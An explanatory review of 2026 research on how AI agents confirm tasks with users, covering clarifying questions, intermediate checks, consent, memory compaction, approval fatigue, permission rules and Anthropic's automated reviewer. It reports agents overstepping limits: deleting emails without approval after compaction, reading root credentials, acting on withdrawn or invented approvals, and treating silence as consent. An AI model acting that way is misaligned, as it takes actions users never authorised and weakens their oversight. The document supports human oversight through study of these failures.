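A second study, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), used logs of real chats. Users asked for clarification in 6% of their messages, and models did so in 2% of theirs. In a comparison set where a person played the assistant, the assistant also asked in only 2% of messages, though the tasks were somewhat different. The logs therefore don't show that models ask less often than a human assistant would. Stronger evidence comes from a test of seven models, including GPT-4o, on requests that probably needed a clarifying or follow-up question. The models responded appropriately about 2% of the time.

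In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, on 48 computer tasks such as setting the permissions on a shared folder. They removed one part of each instruction or made it vague: the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints (what the agent must not do). With complete instructions, the agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs.

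Nobody answered the agents' questions in this test. For the last column of the table, Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent had asked a question and replaced its result with that agent's average result on the complete instruction.

| What the instruction left out | Runs in which the agent asked | Success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
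| The context | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The constraints | 4.9% | 0% | 3.2% |

When the constraints were missing, the agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs but broke an unstated limit every time. Clarifying questions are weak here because an agent can't ask about a rule it has no reason to suspect exists. In one task, an agent that had not been told the limit read a packet of root credentials, which give full control of an account, in all three runs. A confirmation prompt naming the packet would have given the user a chance to object.

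The rate of asking also depends on the harness, the software that manages a model's tools and context. With the same five models, agents asked in 26.6% of incomplete tasks under the NullClaw harness and in 8.5 to 10.7% under the other three. Training can also raise the rate. On a different test, the agent described in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions. Across both vague and clear instructions, its decision on whether to ask was correct about 84% of the time.

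### How much clearer instructions help

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, measured how much unclear wording hurts the performance of agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. They used OSWorld, a set of tasks in which a script checks the result, and rewrote the instructions to state what the script would check, without making the tasks trivial.

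In a separate experiment, agents could retry a failed task up to five times. Some agents learned only that they had failed, while others also received feedback from a simulated user about what didn't match. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.576 | 0.702 | 0.508 |
| Clarified instructions | 0.681 | 0.731 | 0.555 |
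| Retries, told only of failure | 0.645 | 0.732 | 0.623 |
| Retries with feedback | 0.730 | 0.774 | 0.727 |

Clearer instructions removed about a quarter of failures for GPT-5 and about a tenth for the other two models. Most failures therefore had other causes, such as clicking the wrong thing, which restating the task at the start would not have exposed.

This study tested clearer instructions rather than read-back, since the agents restated nothing and no user had to notice an error. The researchers also wrote the new instructions while looking at the marking script, which real users don't have. The gains are therefore closer to what a perfect exchange before the task could achieve than to what users should expect from an ordinary restatement.

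Feedback after a failed attempt added another 4 to 10 percentage points over retries alone. Some misunderstandings may become visible only once the agent has tried the task, which is a reason to check again during the work, at least where a failed attempt does no lasting harm.

### When to check a long task

Most agents let the user confirm the result only at the end. In a preliminary study reported in *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), seven of eight participants were unhappy with this. They usually dealt with errors by checking the result, going back through the steps to find what went wrong, correcting it, and having the agent redo the work.

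Zhou and colleagues built a model that spaces the checks to minimize the total expected time. A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a task has N steps, each of which takes t seconds and goes wrong with probability p. After every k steps, the user spends c seconds checking and always notices any error. If there is one, the agent repeats that block of steps until it gets them all right.

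expected time = (N ÷ k) × (kt + c) ÷ (1 − p)^k

The table uses 20 steps of 30 seconds, a 5% chance of error at each step and 20 seconds per check.

| Steps between checks | Expected time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 minutes |
| 4 | 14.3 minutes |
| 10 | 17.8 minutes |
| 20 (only at the end) | 28.8 minutes |

Checking only at the end is slowest because the agent has a 36% chance of getting all 20 steps right in one attempt. Checking every step wastes time on steps that were fine.

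Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise agents with and without intermediate checks. The checks reduced average completion time by 13.54%, and 39 participants (81%) preferred them. The reduction is much smaller than in the calculation, probably because a user who finds the wrong step doesn't have to repeat everything before it.

These checks cover completed steps, like the completion reports in a trauma team, so they can catch wrong actions as well as misunderstandings. But they save time only if the agent can redo the step. If the agent emails 60 people in step three, a check after step four is too late to stop the emails.

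### Consent before a change

Some tests of customer-service agents penalise changes made without permission. In τ²-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer of a business such as a telephone company and has to follow the company's written policy. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) builds on this test. Where the policy requires consent, its scoring counts only consent given before the change. An agent that sells a customer extra mobile data, for example, must first state the charge and get an explicit yes.

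Stating the charge ties the customer's answer to a particular amount. A customer who says yes to "Shall I sort that out for you?" has not agreed to any price.

*SecondChance* is about what agents do after making a mistake, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line. Each agent takes over a conversation just after the error. A recovery counts as complete if the agent corrects the error, tells the customer about it and finishes the original task. The agent does not have to ask before making the correction. Dokme and colleagues reason that the correction restores the customer's own settings and that asking adds a turn. They also give a stricter count of only the recoveries in which the agent explained the error and got the customer's agreement before correcting it.

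Most of the 12 models in the main study almost never completed a recovery, so the evidence on consent comes mainly from one, GPT-6.1 Sol. The table shows its results from repeated runs, with 54 attempts at each level of help.

| What the agent was told | Complete recoveries | With the customer's agreement first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 9 |
| That an earlier action was a mistake | 27 | 7 |
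| Which action was the mistake | 32 | 2 |
| What the mistake was and how to repair it | 44 | 43 |

As the notice became more specific, the agent got better at fixing the error but less likely to ask first. It may have treated a precise notice as an instruction to fix the problem. The repair guidance in the last row was to explain the error and ask, and the agent nearly always did. In the main study, recoveries took a median of 15 agent calls with this guidance and 11 without it.

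Four extra calls seem reasonable, because the agent has already changed the wrong setting once and would be relying on the same judgement if it corrected the mistake without approval. The customer may also have a reason to keep the mistaken setting. They might already be abroad and using the roaming, for example.

### How an agreement gets lost in memory

A user and an agent can agree on every detail and still get the wrong result if the agent no longer has those details when it acts. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so during long tasks many agents replace the earlier conversation with a summary, a step called compaction.

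*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an experiment modelled on a reported incident. A user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and added, "Don't act until I tell you to." The agent obeyed at first. After context compaction, the user asked it to continue the task, and it deleted ten emails without approval.

Prohibitions seem especially easy to lose. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 user requirements from 44 real coding sessions. About 81% survived compaction, but 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave out or leave alone disappeared, compared with 6.2% of the requested features. An agent can often rediscover a requested feature from half-finished code, but the code doesn't show which files the user said not to touch.

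*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests with much worse losses, in which summaries kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints. Those tests focused on side instructions like the one about the emails, which partly explains the low figure. Extracting the constraints in a separate step and keeping them outside the summary preserved most of them.

An agent can also write a permission into its summary that the user never gave or has since withdrawn. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, found such false approvals in 0.1% of one small model's summaries and 1.3% of another's. In one case, a man approved a renaming and withdrew his approval two steps later, but the agent's summary still listed the approval, with a condition attached. The agent did the renaming in two of four runs with that summary, and in none when Chu replaced the sentence about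 the approval with neutral filler. Across 120 runs from such cases, replacing the sentence reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7, though the effect was weaker in a later set (17 to 11 of 48).

Agents that keep notes between conversations can mistake their own suggestions for the user's decisions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested this with 160 invented situations. In one, an agent offers to decline future sales pitches without asking, and the user either accepts or moves on without answering. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it if the user accepted the offer, and ask if the user didn't answer. Across four models and several memory systems, agents handled both versions correctly in at most 23% of pairs.

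When two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, kept a proposal in memory that the user had not accepted, they stored it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86 to 100% of the time. In effect, they treated silence as agreement, as many pilots do when a controller doesn't answer a read-back.

Even when given the entire conversation, the models got at most 14% of pairs right. Results improved when the researchers added a ledger recording who proposed each arrangement, whether the user accepted it and when it applies, and had software check it before any consequential action. With one memory system, a Qwen model's score rose from 21% to 51% of pairs, and its rate of unauthorised actions fell from 44% to 8%.

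Because an agent can forget instructions, a confirmation can also be more useful just before an action than at the start of a task. Suppose the user had added "but don't tell the client yet" to the meeting request. The agent could restate this correctly at the start and then lose it in compaction. If the agent showed the user the list of recipients just before sending the email, the user could still notice the client's name and stop it from going out.

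## Whether users catch errors when an agent asks them to confirm

Showing the user a list of recipients before sending an email prevents a mistake only if the user reads the list. When an agent restates a task or asks for permission, the user does the hear-back. Trained air traffic controllers miss between 10% and 50% of wrong read-backs. Users have no such training, and they often hand a task to an agent so they can think about something else.

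### An experiment on clarifying questions

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested whether answering an assistant's questions changes how carefully people check its recommendation. They wrote six everyday scenarios, such as choosing a flat, planning a night in New York and buying a smart lock, and gave three of them to each of 180 people. Half the participants got the recommendation straight away, while the rest first answered two questions about their preferences.

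Each scenario involved three decisions, each combining a stated requirement with an open preference. The buyer of the smart lock, for example, needed it installed within a week but could either install it themselves or hire someone. The assistant asked about two of the three decisions. Each person saw one recommendation that met every requirement and two that each violated one requirement. The faulty recommendations still matched the person's answers, so someone who wanted to install the lock themselves might be shown one they could install but that took two weeks to arrive.

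The requirements stayed on the screen, and the researchers had told participants to check each recommendation against them.

| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty recommendations in which the person named the fault | 38% | 30% |

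The difference in the last row could be due to chance. The questions made people more willing to accept both good and bad recommendations, but don't seem to have made them much worse at telling the two apart, because the gap between the acceptance rates was about the same in both groups (22 and 24 percentage points). Accepting more was partly reasonable, since the recommendations now suited people's tastes better and gave them less reason to ask for changes, but it also let more faults through.

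The extra faults that people accepted were mostly in the parts the questions had touched on. People who answered questions accepted 60% of the recommendations with a fault in one of those parts. When the fault was elsewhere, they accepted 43%, close to the 39% in the group that answered no questions.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that people who answer a question and then see the recommendation reflect their answer feel understood, and treat that part of the task as settled. In the example, the buyer has good evidence that the assistant understood who would fit the lock, but none that it remembered the deadline. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. Those who had answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, although their general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly.

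Personalisation could also explain the result. Only the parts the questions covered were sure to match the person's own choices, and people may check something less closely when it suits them. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and both may be true.

The experiment tested questions, not read-backs. A read-back such as "a lock you can fit yourself, in place within a week" would have repeated the deadline, which might have helped users notice that two-week delivery was too late. It might also have made them feel understood and check less. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be stronger, and its participants did not have to live with their choices.

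Afterwards, the researchers explained each fault and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Those who said they had noticed nothing had kept the faulty paragraph 92% of the time. Those who had suspected a problem without identifying it had kept the paragraph almost as often (90%).

### Small errors in reasonable-looking work

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company supervised Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, steps and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three of those six users noticed, but none of the three found the right answer.

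The estimate changed the total but was easy to miss because it was one line in a long record. A second study tested shorter summaries of finished tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants caught the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the two summaries, so the type of summary may not explain the whole difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows the agent's steps, which can be sensible and still produce a wrong number.

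The researchers then built an interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it with 12 people. Users found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A clear, well-organised restatement could have the same drawback, since confident users have less reason to look again.

### Approval fatigue

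Users have to attend to approval prompts much more often than to restatements. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 deployed agent systems used approval prompts in April 2026. A single request to reorganise some code can produce dozens of these prompts.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of the prompts that ask them to confirm a command, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these commands are harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out whether people would catch a harmful command, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17%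 early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing the prompts with automated review. A real developer would still have to be several times more careful than the testers to catch even half of the dangerous commands.

The decline during a session is consistent with habituation, in which people pay less attention to a signal that keeps recurring without consequences. With each harmless prompt, the user learns that clicking "yes" is safe. Controllers at Haneda stopped relying on their runway warnings for a similar reason. Each extra prompt gives the user another chance to catch a mistake, but it may lower the chance that they notice one (n in the formula for residual error) at every later prompt.

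Some software practitioners also say they have become less careful when checking an agent's requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. They were probably less careful than they reported, since people tend to overstate how careful they are. One interviewee complained that checking defeats the purpose of a faster tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

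Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem much more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Among the other developers, 67% did, and the difference was not significant.

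Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%, against 43% of other developers). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and face more prompts.

### Prompts that don't show what will happen

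An attentive user can still approve a harmful action if the prompt doesn't reveal its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of problems with agents' access to files, including deletions and leaked passwords. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. People rarely report the prompts that worked, so these numbers don't measure how often user review fails.

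In one example, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the result. It also offered to stop asking about commands that begin with "sed -i", which would have let the agent edit any file with that command. Short commands can be just as hard to judge, because approving a routine-looking one like "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code that file contains.

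These cases limit the value of showing the user the exact action the agent has prepared. This works for a calendar change because the user can see the effect, which is the new date and the list of recipients. With a shell command, the user has to infer the effect, and even an expert may not be able to.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that asks about effects instead. If a program hidden in a routine command tries to open the user's secret key, the user sees a request to read that file. YoloFS also holds all file changes in a temporary area until the user has reviewed them. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 user responses per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and success rates were almost the same.

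In another 11 tasks, an ordinary-looking command had a destructive side effect. After seeing a list of the changed files, the agent undid the damage in eight tasks. It accepted the changes in the other three, in one case because it mistook the deletion of a source code folder for a normal part of publishing a program. YoloFS held those changes for the user, but no real users took part, so the test doesn't show whether they would have noticed the missing folder. Holding changes back can't help once the agent has read a secret and sent it to someone, so YoloFS asks before the agent opens a file containing secrets.

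### Approving the plan instead of each step

An agent can reduce the number of prompts by asking users to confirm a whole plan instead of each action. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual actions, so they probably read plans more carefully. Plans are less frequent, use ordinary language, and arrive while the user is still thinking about the task.

Users may reject a plan without having found an error in it, because they changed their mind or preferred a different approach. Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans were faulty. Users also can't tell from a plan whether the agent will later depart from it.

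### Rules that users write in advance

Standing rules let users decide once, when they are not in the middle of a task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested them on 113 people who did not work in software. Each participant supervised a fictional agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested.

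One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions first and passed the doubtful ones to the user. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

| | Every action | Automated review first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
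| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the user saw a prompt | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. The difference from the first group remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from the second did not. Yan later added some participants to the rules group without random assignment, though the result was similar without them.

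The rules gave weak protection mainly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. In this group, 148 unrequested actions went ahead. Participants approved 133 of them when prompted, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

Firmer rules would have helped in at least one category. Both actions that read private information were unrequested, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without interfering with the task. Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never" for this category. If all 35 had, the group would have blocked 54% of unrequested actions instead of 40%. But they could not have known in advance that both actions would be unrequested, and "never" rules in other categories blocked 11 actions that the task required.

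It is less clear why people with rules approved more of the prompts they saw. They may have felt that writing a rule had already dealt with the risk, much as people in the clarifying-question experiment seemed to treat a topic as settled. Yan's study can't test this because the three groups did not see the same prompts. People in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how well a design protects users.

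Developers tend to make the opposite mistake and write rules that are too broad. Anthropic reports that about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. Wang and colleagues point out that each click on "always allow" widens an agent's permissions, and that current systems have no principled way to narrow them.

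### Automated review

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a second AI model check the agent's actions and block dangerous ones without asking the user. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026. It blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands given to the 1,053 testers. The testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

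The reviewer does less well at catching actions that go further than the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on 52 real actions of this kind. The reviewer missed 17% of them, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The reviewer has the same weakness as the agent because both have to infer what the user meant. Because auto mode looks for dangerous actions, it would also be unlikely to stop a harmless misunderstanding, such as moving a meeting to the wrong day.

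The benefit depends on what happens after the reviewer flags an action. In Yan's study, the automated reviewer flagged all seven unrequested actions, but it then asked the user, who approved 46% of them. Suppose that an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. The rates from these studies give a rough comparison:

| Method | Prompts the user sees | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
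| The user approves every action | 1,000 | 1 or 2 |
| The reviewer flags actions and the user decides | About 12 | 4 or 5 |
| The reviewer blocks actions itself | 0 | About 8 |

The last method also blocks about four harmless actions, and the agent then has to find another way or ask the user.

Anthropic found a similar advantage for auto mode in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

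### The case for asking

Users want agents to check with them at certain points. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted an agent to pause before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Most participants in Zhou and colleagues' study also preferred intermediate checks, and several people supervising Magentic-UI asked for more clarifying questions, ideally all in one interruption. Users who want checks won't necessarily use them well, but these users asked for a few well-timed ones, which should cause less habituation than a prompt for every command.

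Users also interrupt agents without being asked to confirm anything. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces an Anthropic study, reports that new Claude Code users interrupt the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run for whole sessions without approval about 20% of the time, and the share grows with experience.

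People therefore seem to move from approving each step to watching and interrupting. They may have learned where agents go wrong, or agents that run for longer may give them more to interrupt. Either way, the pattern supports making an agent's work visible and easy to stop more than it supports prompting before every action.

The best evidence that prompts can work comes from the first group in Yan's study, who refused 60% of the unrequested actions, while Anthropic's testers refused only 14% of the dangerous commands. Participants in Yan's study saw just 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested, so they had good reason to stay alert. Real agents make far fewer mistakes per action, which makes them harder to catch. Designers can still keep prompts few and plain, and save them for actions that people already take seriously. In the survey by Salerno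 and colleagues, 76.6% of practitioners said they looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges.
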